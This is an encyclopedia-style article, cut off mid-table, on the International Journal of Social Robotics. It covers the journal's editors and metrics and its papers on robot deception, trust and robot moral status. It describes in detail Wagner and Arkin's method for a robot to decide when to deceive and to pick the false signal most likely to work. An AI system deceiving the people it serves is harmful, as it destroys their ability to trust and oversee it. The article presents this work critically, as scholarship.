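# The International Journal of Social Robotics and its work on robot ethics and moral status

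## What the journal is and who runs it

The International Journal of Social Robotics is a peer-reviewed journal about robots that interact with people. Springer has published it since 2009. Most of its papers are by engineers who build such robots or researchers who study how people respond to them. It also publishes work on robot ethics, including papers on whether a robot may deceive the person it serves and whether anyone could wrong a machine. The journal's page on Springer Professional, the publisher's German portal, lists 109 issues from the first volume to the second issue of 2026. The volumes through 2025 average about six issues each, but the journal now publishes ten a year.

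The journal's *Aims and scope* defines social robotics as the study of robots that can interact and communicate with one another, with humans and with their environment, "within the social and cultural structure attached to its role". The last phrase separates the field from the rest of robotics. A welding arm in a car plant may work a few metres from people without having a social role, whereas a robot receptionist has one, and visitors tend to greet it, take turns and keep a polite distance.

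The statement lists ethics and philosophy alongside aesthetic design and studies of social impact. The 21 topics that follow include "Roboethics in human society" (roboethics is the ethics of designing and using robots) and the social acceptance and impact of robots. Most of the others are technical or psychological, such as sensor fusion, navigation and the modelling of human behaviour. Springer Professional lists robo-ethicists among the intended readers, along with students, engineers, social scientists and toy companies.

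### The basic terms

Suppose a care home buys a small talking robot to remind residents about their medicine. It is a social robot, a machine meant to interact and communicate with people in a social setting. Human–robot interaction, or HRI, is the study of how people and robots deal with one another. One resident says goodnight to the robot every evening and remarks, when the battery runs low, that it must be tired. The resident is anthropomorphizing the robot, which means attributing human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. People can do this without believing the robot is really tired, and the resident may know that the battery is just low.

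Suppose the robot logs a dose that the resident never took, and she falls ill. The manufacturer may be at fault, or the staff who relied on the log. If the robot itself could also be at fault, it would be a moral agent, a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can hold responsible for what it does.

A visiting grandchild then kicks the robot across the room. The child has wronged the home, which has to pay for the repair. Whether the child has also wronged the robot is a separate question. If so, the robot is a moral patient, a being that others can wrong and whose treatment matters for its own sake. Moral status is the broader term for a being's standing in moral reasoning, and it covers both what the being owes others and what they owe it.

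A being can be a moral patient without being a moral agent. The usual example is a newborn baby, to whom adults have duties but whom nobody blames for anything. The resident's saying goodnight to the robot doesn't show that the robot is either one, since people also talk to their cars. Much of the ethical work in the journal is about the difference between how people treat a robot and what the robot is.

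### The editors

Shuzhi Sam Ge, an engineer at the National University of Singapore, was the founding editor-in-chief, and Oussama Khatib of Stanford University's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory was co-editor. Agnieszka Wykowska had joined them by 2019, when the three published *Editorial* together. All three held the title of editor-in-chief when they opened the twelfth volume in January 2020 (Ge, Wykowska and Khatib, 2020).

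Wykowska, by contrast, is a cognitive neuroscientist with a doctorate in psychology from Munich. She leads a research unit on social cognition in human–robot interaction at the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa. In 2016 she won a European Research Council grant to study when people attribute intentionality to robots, that is, when they explain a robot's behaviour by beliefs and desires rather than by its machinery. This psychological question is closely related to the moral one, because people who see intentions in a robot may also be more likely to blame it or feel sorry for it.

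Serena Ivaldi, who works on humanoid robots and human–robot collaboration at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, became editor-in-chief in 2021. Her page at Loria, a computer science laboratory in Nancy, dates her term from 2021 to 2024. Ge stepped back at some point in these years, and did not sign *Editorial* (Ivaldi, Wykowska and Khatib, 2023), which opened the fifteenth volume. In 2024 Springer's home page for the journal listed Wykowska and Ivaldi as editors-in-chief, Khatib as co-editor-in-chief and Ge as founding editor-in-chief.

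Wykowska is still editor-in-chief, according to her Italian Institute of Technology staff profile, *Agnieszka Wykowska*, which lists publications as late as 2026. She signed the January 2025 editorial with Mary Ellen Foster, a senior lecturer in human–robot interaction at Glasgow. Ivaldi's term had ended the year before, so Foster most likely replaced her as joint editor-in-chief at the start of 2025. Foster's exact title is less certain than Wykowska's, because her University of Glasgow staff page, *Dr Mary Ellen Foster*, lists no role at the journal. The journal's own page, *Meet the Editors-in-Chief and Managing Editors*, still lists Ivaldi alongside Wykowska.

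Foster is a computer scientist who builds robots and other artificial characters that people can talk to face to face. Her recent projects include a robot to distract children during distressing procedures in a hospital emergency department. None of the five people who have led the journal works mainly in ethics. The managing editors, who handle its daily business, come from social robotics and psychology, though one, Amroté Getu, studies trust and moral decision-making in human–robot interaction.

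### Reach

A journal's impact factor, which the data company Clarivate publishes, is the average number of citations in one year to the journal's papers from the previous two years. Springer gave the journal's impact factor as 4.7 for 2022. The figure for 2023 was 3.8, according to *International Journal of Social Robotics*, a page on X-MOL, a Chinese site that collects journal data. Springer also counted 752,573 downloads in 2023.

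Scopus, the citation database of the publisher Elsevier, uses a longer window. Its CiteScore is the number of citations over four years to papers published in those same years, divided by the number of those papers. The journal's 2024 score was 11.2 (5,655 citations to 505 papers), which ranked it second among 854 philosophy titles. A newer listing, LetPub's *International Journal of Social Robotics*, has a CiteScore of 9.8. LetPub, a company that sells editing services to scientists, doesn't date the score, but its philosophy category has grown to 891 titles, which suggests the 2025 edition. The ranks in that listing are as follows.

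| Scopus subject | Rank | Position from the top |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 4 of 891 | 0.4% |
| Social psychology | 14 of 315 | 4.4% |
| Electrical and electronic engineering | 114 of 1,030 | 11.1% |
| Control and systems engineering | 46 of 390 | 11.8% |
| General computer science | 33 of 241 | 13.7% |
| Human–computer interaction | 43 of 196 | 21.9% |

Every row uses the same score of 9.8. That score puts the journal near the very top of philosophy but only in the top quarter of human–computer interaction, because papers in most philosophy journals collect far fewer citations than papers in computing. Scopus does not separate the journal's philosophical papers from the rest when ranking it, so a much-cited study of robot navigation raises the philosophy rank as much as an equally cited essay on robot rights. The rank suggests that ethicists who publish here share a journal with widely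 cited work, but it is a poor guide to how philosophers regard their papers. LetPub ranks the journal 18th of 48 robotics journals by Clarivate's impact factor.

According to LetPub, the journal publishes 129 articles a year in ten issues. About two-thirds (66.57%) are gold open access, meaning the publisher makes them free to read from the day they appear. The rest require a subscription.

### How much of it is ethics

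An ordinary issue of the journal may contain no ethics. Ge, Wykowska and Khatib's editorial for the January 2020 issue describes each of its twenty papers, and none of them argues about right and wrong. Ten are engineering papers that offer a method or a device, such as a program that scores the beauty of a robot's dance poses, a gait generator for a two-legged robot, or a way to calculate how a robot should turn an object before handing it over. Nine study people, on topics such as Finnish care workers' readiness for robots, teenagers' wish for an emotional bond with one, and how it feels to clap hands with a machine. The last paper, Conor McGinn's *Why do robots need a head?*, reviews design choices and proposes a classification of robot faces and heads. This division is rough, since several of the engineering papers end with a user test.

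Two of the nine studies of people come close to robot ethics. Debora Zanatto and colleagues measured trust by whether participants accepted or rejected a robot's recommendations. Trust depended on how humanlike the robot was and on how humanlike the robot they had encountered earlier was. Laura Aymerich-Franch, Sameer Kishore and Mel Slater gave participants a robot body to act through and then had the robot misbehave on its own. Some participants felt guilty about conduct they had neither chosen nor intended. Findings like these matter to ethicists, who may want to know where people place blame when a robot does harm, though the findings do not settle who deserves the blame.

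A single issue from 2020 is a small sample, but the special issues the journal advertised in 2024 follow the same pattern. *Journal updates*, Springer's notice board for the journal, listed eight, on subjects such as robot avatars, predicting human movement and robots that assist older people. Only the guest editors of the issue on nursing care explicitly asked for contributions from ethics.

Papers on ethics are therefore a small part of what the journal publishes, and they appear irregularly. The journal once published a special issue on virtuous robotics, which applies the ethics of character to robots. It had earlier published Alan Wagner and Ronald Arkin's paper on giving robots the ability to deceive.

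### The Godspeed questionnaire

In one of the journal's most influential papers, published in its first volume in 2009, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues proposed a standard questionnaire for measuring people's impressions of a robot. Until then, research groups had tended to write their own questions, which made it hard to compare one robot with another. Researchers call the questionnaire the Godspeed scales, and later papers have cited it thousands of times.

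The questionnaire consists of pairs of opposite words with five points between them. After encountering a robot or watching a video of one, the participant marks a point for each pair, and the researcher averages the marks within each scale.

| Scale | What it measures | Example of a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | How humanlike the robot seems | Machinelike – humanlike |
| Animacy | How alive it seems | Dead – alive |
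| Likeability | How pleasant an impression it makes | Unfriendly – friendly |
| Perceived intelligence | How capable and sensible it seems | Incompetent – competent |
| Perceived safety | How at ease the participant feels | Anxious – relaxed |

Foster's publications show some of the ways researchers use it. The University of Glasgow lists five conference papers from 2018 alone in which she and three colleagues, Amol Deshmukh, Bart Craenen and Alessandro Vinciarelli, related robot gestures to Godspeed scores. One tested whether the ratings changed with the size and speed of a robot's gestures. *The More I Understand it, the Less I Like it* compared the ratings with how well people understood the gestures.

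The scales have limits that matter for work on moral status. The pair "artificial – lifelike" belongs to both the anthropomorphism scale and the animacy scale, so the two scores will tend to rise together whatever the robot is like. The safety scale measures how nervous the participant feels, and a person can feel relaxed beside a dangerous machine. One pair in the anthropomorphism scale, "unconscious – conscious", concerns whether the robot seems to have a mind, but the scale's score averages it with ratings of how naturally the robot moves. No pair measures whether participants think it would be wrong to harm the robot. A care-home resident could rate the medicine robot as friendly, lively and clever and still think that a grandchild who kicked it had wronged only the home.

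## Robots that deceive, and whether people should trust them

### The hiding robot

In *Acting Deceptively* (2011), Wagner and Arkin tried to give a robot the ability to recognise when deceiving someone would be useful and to choose the deception most likely to work. Both men were at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and the US Office of Naval Research funded the work. They borrowed their definition of deception from biology: "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". By this definition, a robot can deceive without having a mind, just as a grasshopper coloured like moss deceives its predators without intending to.

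Wagner and Arkin's running example is a valuable robot at a military base that enemy soldiers are about to overrun. The robot has to hide, and it can gain by misleading the soldiers because its fate depends on where they search and its interests conflict with theirs. Wagner and Arkin turn these two facts into general conditions for deception. A robot gains nothing by lying if the other party's choice doesn't affect it, or if both parties want the same thing.

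Wagner and Arkin's program scores a situation for interdependence (how much each party's results depend on the other) and for correspondence, which runs from −1 when interests are opposed to 1 when they coincide. It recommends deception when interdependence is above 0.49 and correspondence is below −0.33. They tried it on five situations from game theory.

| Situation | Interdependence | Correspondence | Deceive? |
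|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative: both do best by working together | 0.5 | 1.0 | No |
| Competitive: one side's gain is the other's loss | 0.5 | −1.0 | Yes |
| Trust: cooperating is best, but only if the other does too | 1.0 | 0.2 | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma: each gains by betraying a cooperative partner | 0.8 | −0.8 | Yes |
| Chicken: each chooses between a safe action and a risky one | 1.0 | 0.2 | Depends on the payoffs |

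The answers mostly match common sense, though chicken has the same two scores as the trust situation, so it should also get a plain no. Wagner and Arkin say that a situation "warrants" deception, which is misleading because the program finds situations in which a lie would benefit the liar, and a swindler's dealings with a pensioner would easily pass that test.

### Choosing the lie

The robot chooses a lie using an outcome matrix, a table of what each party gains or loses under every combination of their actions. If the robot hides in the left of three corridors and the soldier searches there, the soldier gets +10 and the robot −10. If the soldier searches either of the others, the numbers are reversed. Only the robot knows this true matrix. It then lays muddy tracks to the centre corridor. If the soldier believes the tracks, the soldier acts on a different table, which Wagner and Arkin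 call the induced matrix.

| Soldier searches | True payoff to the soldier | Payoff the soldier expects after seeing the tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Left | +10 | −10 |
| Centre | −10 | +10 |
| Right | −10 | −10 |

The robot works backwards from the belief it is trying to create. It finds the search that would be worst for it, subtracts 20 from the soldier's payoff for that search and adds 20 to the payoffs for the others. In the resulting table, the left corridor looks bad and the other two look good, which is enough because either wrong corridor will do. The robot then predicts what the soldier would conclude from each false signal available to it, and uses the one whose result comes closest to that table. In one worked example, heat, sound and tracks all point to the right-hand corridor, and the robot calculates a 93% chance that the soldier will believe them.

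How well a robot can predict whether a deception will work depends on what it knows about its target. A false sound, for example, won't mislead a searcher without a microphone. Wagner and Arkin tested this in simulated games of hide-and-seek, with thirty runs at each level of knowledge. The searcher had some combination of infrared, hearing and vision, or no sensors at all, and the hider could ask up to three questions about them. The deception succeeded 78% of the time with no questions and 95% with three. Searchers with no sensors, who could only guess, still missed the hider in about 66% of games, so the 78% partly reflects chance. The effect of knowledge is the more important result for social robots, because a robot that spends months with one care-home resident could learn far more about her than three answers would reveal.

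They then ran 20 trials with two small wheeled robots. Coloured markers stood along the routes to three hiding places. The hider drove towards one place, knocking over the markers that usually fell on that route, then changed course. The searcher looked at which markers were still standing and went to the most likely hiding place. The trick worked in 15 trials. In the other five, the hider had knocked over the wrong markers or missed them.

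A searcher choosing at random would have missed the hider about 13 times in 20, so the result isn't strong evidence that the method works better than chance. Wagner and Arkin chose not to run a comparison because they thought beating a weak opponent would prove little. They presented the trials as showing that a real robot could learn such signals and use them despite its clumsiness. The victim in both hide-and-seek experiments was another robot.

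In the paper's short section on ethics, Wagner and Arkin admit that others could use the techniques for "nefarious purposes". They ask professional societies to discuss what rules should bind designers before such robots are common. In *Researchers Give Robots the Capability for Deceptive Behavior*, Georgia Tech's 2010 announcement, Wagner added that most social robots would probably deceive only rarely.

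The civilian uses they propose include a rescue robot that lies to calm a panicking victim. This example fits their theory badly. The robot's purpose is to get the victim out alive, so its goals conflict with the victim's only briefly, and the lie mainly benefits the victim.

### Deception that nobody intended

Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey argued in 2021 that an analysis of robot deception should start with the person deceived rather than the deceiver. In their view, a person who believes that a robot cares about her has been deceived, even if its makers only wanted to entertain her. They compare this to the baby dolls that some care homes give to people with dementia. The manufacturers meant the dolls as toys, but some residents come to believe that the doll is a real baby and give up their own bed for it.

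Wagner and Arkin could accept this, since their definition doesn't require intention either. The main difference is that Wagner and Arkin count the gain to the deceiver, whereas the Sharkeys consider how the false belief affects the person who holds it, and call deception wrong when it does harm. They don't object to harmless illusions, such as a robot show for an audience that knows the trick.

The Sharkeys fear harms from two kinds of mistake. People may think a robot has feelings. A lonely resident might confide in it without knowing who else will hear, or her family might visit less because she seems to have company. People may also think a robot understands more than it does and leave it in charge. A robot minding children would have to tell a child who picks up scissors for a craft project from one who is about to poke them into a toaster. The evidence for the emotional harms is indirect,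 as the Sharkeys admit, because no ethics board would approve an experiment in which children were raised among robots.

The Sharkeys also deny that a robot could be to blame. When Arkin and his colleagues later wrote that their robots had deceived an observer, the Sharkeys replied that a programmer had written the deceptive behaviour by hand and was responsible for it. For sensitive uses, they want the burden of proof to fall on the manufacturer, as it does with medicines.

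The legal philosopher John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal* (2020), had already answered an earlier version of this worry, which he found in the Sharkeys' previous work and in the writings of Sherry Turkle, a critic of companion robots. He thinks the critics run together three things:

- External state deception is a false signal about the world, as when a medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment.
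- Superficial state deception is a signal that the robot has a capacity or feeling that it lacks.
- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity that the robot does have. Danaher's example is a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while filming them with a concealed camera.

Danaher would judge a robot's lies about the world by the same rules as a human's. He also argues that a robot's show of feeling is usually not deception. Nobody can look directly into another mind. Danaher's partner knows that he loves her only from what he says and does, and he sees no reason to demand more of a robot. If a robot consistently behaved like a friend across a wide range of situations, its owner would have as much reason to believe in the friendship as in one with a person. This view, which he calls ethical behaviourism, concerns what counts as evidence of feelings and leaves open what feelings are.

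Danaher condemns hidden state deception more strongly than other kinds because it can amount to betrayal. He uses the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as buying a coffee, and thick ones, such as friendship, which carry duties of loyalty. If a company sells a robot as a companion and the robot secretly gathers data for the company, the robot violates the loyalty that its friendly manner led the user to expect. Danaher points out the irony that someone who thinks the friendship was fake from the start will struggle to explain why the spying is worse than spying by a phone.

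Danaher's argument is weakest where it compares robots with human partners. His partner can't inspect how his mind works, but engineers can inspect a robot's design. If they can see that the medicine robot in the care home complains of tiredness whenever its battery falls below a set level, they know something about the complaint that they couldn't learn from behaviour alone. For a robot that simple, Danaher's own standard leads to much the same conclusion as the Sharkeys', because the robot's behaviour is too limited to support a belief in real tiredness. He would call the display incomplete, while they would ask whether the resident believes it and whether the belief hurts her. The Sharkeys' questions are more useful to a care home deciding whether to buy the robot.

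### What the public thinks

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary people draw Danaher's distinctions. Each of 498 participants read one of three stories, rated how deceptive the robot was and said how much they approved of what it did.

| Kind of deception | Story | Approval (−100 to 100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Answered "yes, deceptive" |
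|---|---|---|---|---|
| External state | A care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's that her dead husband will be home soon | 22.7 | 62.4 | 55% |
| Hidden state | A cleaning robot in a holiday rental films a guest without the guest's knowledge | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% |
| Superficial state | A shop robot carrying a couch says it will be sore tomorrow | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% |

People judged the secret filming most harshly, as Danaher would. About 80% of those who read that story named someone other than the robot as a deceiver, usually the owner of the house, compared with about a quarter or fewer for the other two stories. Most readers of the Alzheimer's story offered a justification for the lie, typically that it spared the woman pain.

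Responses to the couch story count against Danaher's view. More than half of its readers called the robot's complaint deceptive, and on average they disapproved. Rosero and colleagues had expected this case to leave more people unsure than the others, since philosophers disagree about it, but it didn't. The story is not quite a fair test of Danaher's view, however, because readers were told outright that the robot cannot have feelings. His argument concerns people who can judge only from the robot's behaviour.

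A larger problem with the comparison is that each kind of deception appeared in only one story, and the stories also differ in other ways. The lie about the husband is kind, the filming invades a guest's privacy, and the complaint about soreness leaves a co-worker to do the robot's share of the lifting. If the external lie had been Danaher's medical robot selling needless treatment, approval would surely have been lower. The survey shows that people don't treat all robot deception alike, but it can't show whether they distinguish cases by his categories or by who gets hurt.

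### What happens to people whom robots deceive

For their systematic review *Deception in HRI and its Implications* (2025), Esposito, Rossi and Rossi looked for experiments in which a robot deceived the participants themselves, rather than ones in which participants only read about a lie. They kept 16 studies from 439 database records, with 2,663 participants in all. One study accounts for 1,565 of them, and several others had fewer than 25.

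Trust in a robot usually fell after it lied or gave wrong information. In one experiment with 14 adults, a robot made a mistake, denied it and blamed its human partner, and the participants then gave it fewer tokens in a game that measures trust. In a memory game, players rated the robot as less reliable if it had given them wrong suggestions. In a driving simulation, a robot lied about police on the road, and trust dropped whichever apology it gave afterwards.

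Deception had other effects, some of them welcome. Players found a robot that cheated at rock-paper-scissors more engaging than an honest one. Those who saw it change its hand after seeing theirs thought it was deliberately trying to win, while those who heard it announce the wrong result more often thought it had malfunctioned. In another study, robots that said they were pleased to work with people, or claimed to share their exercise preferences, got them to do more repetitions than a neutral robot did. Most participants thought the pretence was acceptable or did not consider it deception. In a whack-a-mole game, a robot secretly evened out the wins, and players who learned of this were still willing to play again.

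One of the small studies is relevant to the Sharkeys' fear that people will become attached to robots. Fourteen older adults spent time with a robot that displayed emotions. Most formed little attachment to it, but a few were strongly attached from the beginning and stayed that way, so a group average would hide the people the Sharkeys worry about.

Esposito and colleagues agree with the Sharkeys on responsibility, treating the robot as an instrument of the people who build it. They also choose not to distinguish superficial from hidden state deception, following the political scientist Henrik Skaug Sætra, who objects that people infer hidden states from surface ones, so a false show of feeling can also be a betrayal. But they included only deception that researchers had programmed on purpose, so their evidence leaves out unintended illusions, where the Sharkeys' argument is strongest.

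Recent research includes work on playful tricks, such as *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025). In May 2026 the organisers of *Towards Ethical Deception (TED) in HRI* (2026), a workshop on deception meant to help the user, announced that the journal would publish more research on robot deception in a special issue.

### Trust and refusal

Deception by robots can damage trust only if people already trust them to some degree. The journal's broadest survey of that trust is *A systematic review of attitudes, anxiety, acceptance, and trust towards social robots* (Naneva, Sarda Gou and colleagues, 2020). It gathered 97 studies with more than 13,000 participants and converted their results to a common scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). It also examined whether scores varied with the robot's design and use, the kind of contact people had with it, and who the people were.

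A common scale lets researchers compare studies that used different questionnaires, but it also hides how much the meaning of "trust" can vary. In the deception experiments, some researchers measured trust by tokens in a game, some by whether people took the robot's advice, and others by ratings of the robot's honesty. A resident might trust the medicine robot to know when the next dose is due but not to keep a secret. The review also predates robots that use large language models to converse, which may seem to understand far more than the machines in those 97 studies.

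An average, high or low, also can't show how much trust robots deserve. Trust is a mistake when the robot is unreliable or works for someone else, and the guest in the holiday rental would have been better off with less of it. Distrust can also do harm, as when a resident ignores a correct reminder. People need their trust to match what the robot can do and whose interests it serves, and concealment makes that harder.

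A robot that obeys everyone is predictable, but it is only as trustworthy as the person giving the orders. *Why and How Robots Should Say "No"*, which Gordon Briggs and colleagues published in the journal in 2022, is about robots that refuse improper commands and how they should word their refusals.

Suppose a relative tells the medicine robot to record a dose that the resident never took. The robot could avoid making the false record by pretending that its memory is full, or it could say that it won't record a dose it didn't see. The relative may be annoyed either way, and Rosero and colleagues note that a robot can lose people's trust whenever it breaks one norm to keep another. But if the robot refuses openly, the relative can dispute its reason, and someone can correct it if it is wrong about the dose.

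## Arguments over whether robots deserve moral consideration

### Levy and the conscious robot

While the papers on deception and trust are about what robots may do to people, David Levy's *The Ethical Treatment of Artificially Conscious Robots* (2009), published in the journal's first volume, is about how people ought to treat robots. Levy, who had recently published a book on love and sex with robots, observed that hardly anyone in roboethics was asking this question. Almost everyone was asking whether it was right to build or use a robot for some purpose.

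His main argument is that some robots will exhibit consciousness, and that any being that exhibits consciousness deserves ethical treatment, so people will have to treat those robots ethically. If this is right, it doesn't matter that a company built the robot or that somebody owns it. The argument doesn't apply to the medicine robot in the care home, because nobody has reason to think it is conscious.

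Levy's argument depends on what consciousness is, but he chose not to define it. Elisabeth Hildt reports in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that he thought people agreed well enough about the word and wrote, "let us simply use the word and get on with it". But the word has at least two meanings. The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like, from access consciousness, which is having information available for reasoning and guiding behaviour. A robot that registers damage to its arm and plans around it has something like access consciousness. But hurting a dog is wrong because the pain feels bad to the dog, and such a robot might feel nothing. When De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks surveyed the public for *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (2022), they left the word out because they considered it too complex to be meaningful, and asked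 about capacities such as feeling pain and pleasure.

Levy cites experiments on behaviour that might reveal consciousness. In one, Japanese researchers studied how a small robot responded to its own mirror image, much as Gordon Gallup had done with primates. However, an engineer could program a robot to pass a mirror test without giving it any feelings.

David Gunkel, in *The Rights of Machines*, doubts that any test could settle the matter. He describes Simroid, a robot for training dentists that cries out when a student "hurts" it. Like Danaher, Gunkel stresses that nobody can look into another mind. He argues that if Simroid's cry doesn't prove that it feels pain, a cry from a dog or a stranger isn't certain proof either. This overstates the likeness, because a dog shares an evolutionary history with people and has a similar nervous system, whereas Simroid was designed to cry out so that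 students would notice their mistakes. Gunkel also repeats Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's point that the surest way to show that robots can suffer would be to build one that does, which might itself be wrong.

### Hassan's self-preservation test

Mohamed Hassan's proposal, which the journal published online in 2023, relies on a different property, self-preservation. Hassan holds that it is both necessary and sufficient for moral consideration, so anything that preserves itself deserves consideration and nothing else does. The proposal is attractive because an observer can see whether a robot protects itself but can't see whether it is conscious.

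A robot vacuum cleaner preserves itself by returning to its dock before the battery runs out and backing away from stairs, but its owner does it no wrong by switching it off for good. Self-preservation is therefore not sufficient for moral consideration. Hassan could answer that real self-preservation means caring whether one survives. But caring is a mental state, and an observer would have to find out whether the robot has it, which is the same difficulty that Levy's argument faced.

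One objection to treating self-preservation as necessary for moral consideration is the case of a hospital patient so depressed that she has stopped eating and no longer moves out of the way of danger. She does nothing to preserve herself, yet a nurse who pinched her for fun would plainly wrong her. A defender of the proposal might reply that her body still heals cuts and fights infection, but by that standard a dandelion would also qualify. The proposal therefore needs two meanings of self-preservation, a broad one that includes the patient if it is to be a necessary condition and a narrow one that excludes the vacuum cleaner if it is to be a sufficient condition.

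In *Robots with Moral Status?*, David DeGrazia (2022) offers a rival criterion, that robots gain moral status if and only if they become sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences. This gives the right answer in both cases, since the patient can suffer and the vacuum cleaner can't. Sentience is hard to detect, for the reasons Gunkel gives, so the criterion is much harder to apply, but that doesn't justify adopting an easier test that gives the wrong answers.

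### Cruel habits

Levy also argued that children who see adults shout at or hit a humanlike robot may come to think they can treat people the same way. This concern applies even if the robot feels nothing. It is a version of what Robert Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, calls the "cruel habits" argument.

The argument goes back to Immanuel Kant, who thought that animals had no moral status because they weren't rational. He still condemned cruelty to them because he thought people who grow insensitive to animal suffering are more likely to treat other people badly. The modern version applies the same reasoning to robots. On this view, the grandchild who kicked the medicine robot did it no wrong, but the adults should stop him because kicking it could make him more likely to hurt his sister.

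Whether he would is an empirical question, and Sparrow thinks it is too contested to base the argument on. People have debated the same question for decades over violent video games and pornography. Many social psychologists and some feminists consider it obvious that enjoying depictions of violence or sexism makes people behave worse, but many scholars of games and culture find little or no evidence for this and point to the lack of any visible effect on national rates of violent or sexual crime. An argument that starts from this disputed premise will persuade only people who already accept it.

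Sparrow doesn't deny that cruelty to robots may affect how people behave elsewhere. He doubts that what people enjoy in fantasy never affects what they do, since companies pay for advertising because it works. He also warns his colleagues in robotics that they depend on a similar premise. A robot that teaches children is useful only if what they learn from it carries over into the rest of their lives, and researchers who claim that it does can't easily deny that the effects of cruelty to robots carry over too.

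### Kicking the robot dog

Sparrow's alternative draws on virtue ethics, the ethics of character, and appeared in the journal's February 2021 special issue on virtuous robotics. In the opening paper, *Can Robots Make us Better Humans?*, Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues describe the hope behind the project, that well-designed robots might help their users become better people, but Sparrow's paper gives reasons to doubt it.

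He begins with a video that the robot maker Boston Dynamics released in 2015. A man kicks a four-legged robot called Spot hard in the side to show that it can keep its balance. The video had some 20 million views by the time Sparrow wrote, and many commenters felt sorry for the robot or called the kick cruel. (Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues had published an experiment on such reactions in the journal in 2013.)

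Sparrow adds harder cases for readers who feel nothing for Spot. One man buys a lifelike robot dog that cowers and yelps, and beats it to "death" with a baseball bat. Another speaks politely to his white robot butler but swears at his black one and beats it. Someone builds a robot that looks like a former partner and sexually assaults it. None of these robots feels anything, and nobody damages another person's property, but Sparrow expects many readers to think all three people have done something wrong.

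Virtue ethics can explain why abusing a robot is wrong without predicting what the abuser will do next. Character consists partly of what a person feels and enjoys, and only a cruel person would enjoy "torturing" a robot dog. That enjoyment is enough to make the conduct vicious, even if the man with the bat never harms a real animal. By this reasoning, the Boston Dynamics demonstrator who kicked Spot is less open to criticism, because he was testing the robot and may have taken no pleasure in it.

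If cruelty to a robot dog reveals a cruel character, then patting it every day, taking it for walks, giving it treats and speaking to it gently ought to reveal a kind one. But Sparrow has no inclination to praise this behavior, and he thinks he is right not to.

Part of Sparrow's explanation is that people generally judge virtue more strictly than vice. They condemn a bungled murder attempt nearly as much as murder, but they praise a bungled attempt to help far less than actual help. If the attempt to help could never have succeeded, they may even doubt that the person meant well. He thinks this caution is sensible, because overlooking vice harms a community more than failing to praise virtue. He admits that this shows only that kindness to a robot deserves less credit than kindness to a dog, whereas he wants to show that it deserves none.

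He turns to practical wisdom, which Aristotle thought every virtue required. A person with practical wisdom understands what makes a human life good, can tell what to pursue in a particular situation, and knows enough about how the world works to act on it. Kindness aims at the welfare of creatures that can fare well or badly. A wise person would know that a robot dog isn't one of them and that patting it does nothing for anyone's welfare. Patting it as if it were shows a lack of practical wisdom, so it isn't real kindness. Vice doesn't require practical wisdom, since a person can be badly confused about the world and still be cruel.

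Sparrow allows for two kinds of exception. Someone who winces when a robot dog is kicked may be thinking of real dogs, in which case the wince is evidence of a kind disposition. Someone who reasonably mistakes the robot for a real dog may also show it real kindness, though Sparrow thinks engineers are a long way from building a robot that could fool a sensible person for more than a moment. A care-home resident with dementia who takes a robot for a living pet is a hard case for him, because her mistake is unreasonable by ordinary standards but not her fault.

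Sparrow's argument is weaker than it looks, because he judges cruelty to robots by what it reveals about the person but kindness by whether it could do any good. Yet he concedes that being kind to a robot is "some evidence of a kind disposition". If evidence of a cruel disposition justifies blame, evidence of a kind one should justify at least a little praise. The comparison with murder doesn't justify the different standards, because a would-be murderer believes that the victim can die, whereas the man with the bat knows he is hitting a machine.

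### Coeckelbergh's reply

Mark Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, argues that vice requires practical knowledge. Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna who also wrote for the special issue, understands vice as a habit of deliberately doing wrong. To do wrong deliberately, a person must know something about the object, how to harm it, and why harming it is bad. Someone who knew none of this would have an excuse, just as Sparrow excuses a person who honestly mistakes a robot for a dog. If virtue and vice both require practical knowledge, the asymmetry between them disappears.

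People condemn cruelty to robots more readily than they praise kindness to them, but this difference could disappear in two ways. A man who hits a robot with a bat knows that it can't suffer. If cruelty requires correctly believing that one is causing harm, he isn't cruel, just as an owner who pats the robot isn't kind, and neither deserves judgement. Coeckelbergh would prefer people to praise kindness to robots as readily as they condemn cruelty.

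He argues for praise by comparing kindness to robots with training in a simulator. A pilot who practises in a simulator acquires real flying skills, and a person might practise kindness on a robot to be kind to people later. Sparrow accepts that this could happen and denies only that the practice is itself kindness. The comparison also assumes that habits formed with robots carry over to people, a premise Sparrow found too disputed to use.

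Coeckelbergh is more persuasive when he argues that Sparrow has brought the robot's nature back into the discussion. Virtue ethics was attractive because it let people judge the man with the bat without first settling what the robot was. But Sparrow says that kindness to robots isn't real because robots feel nothing, so his argument depends on an answer to Levy's question. If engineers built a robot dog that could feel, patting it might be real kindness by Sparrow's own reasoning.

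Coeckelbergh also distrusts anyone who claims to know what another being needs. He recalls that white men denied rights to women and non-white people while asserting that those people had lesser or different needs. Companies that sell robots as "friends" have their own reasons for describing them that way. He favours a relational approach, in which a being's moral standing depends on how people talk about it and live with it, rather than on properties it has by itself. Hildt objects that nobody accepts such views for human beings. For example, a hermit has the same rights as a popular neighbour.

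### Testing the asymmetry

Sparrow regretted never having run an experiment to find out how many people shared his intuitions, though audiences at his talks often seemed to. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*.

The researchers wrote 40 short stories about people dealing with robots and arranged them in ten levels, from least to most morally permissible. Each level had four stories, one for each of the classical virtues of prudence, justice, courage and temperance. The 146 participants, all US adults, each read the four stories at a single level, so about 15 people judged each level. They rated the character of the person in each story on 24 statements, then rated how permissible the conduct was, all on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives one story from each of five levels, with the average character score for all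 four stories at that level.

| Level | One of the four stories | Average character score |
|---|---|---|
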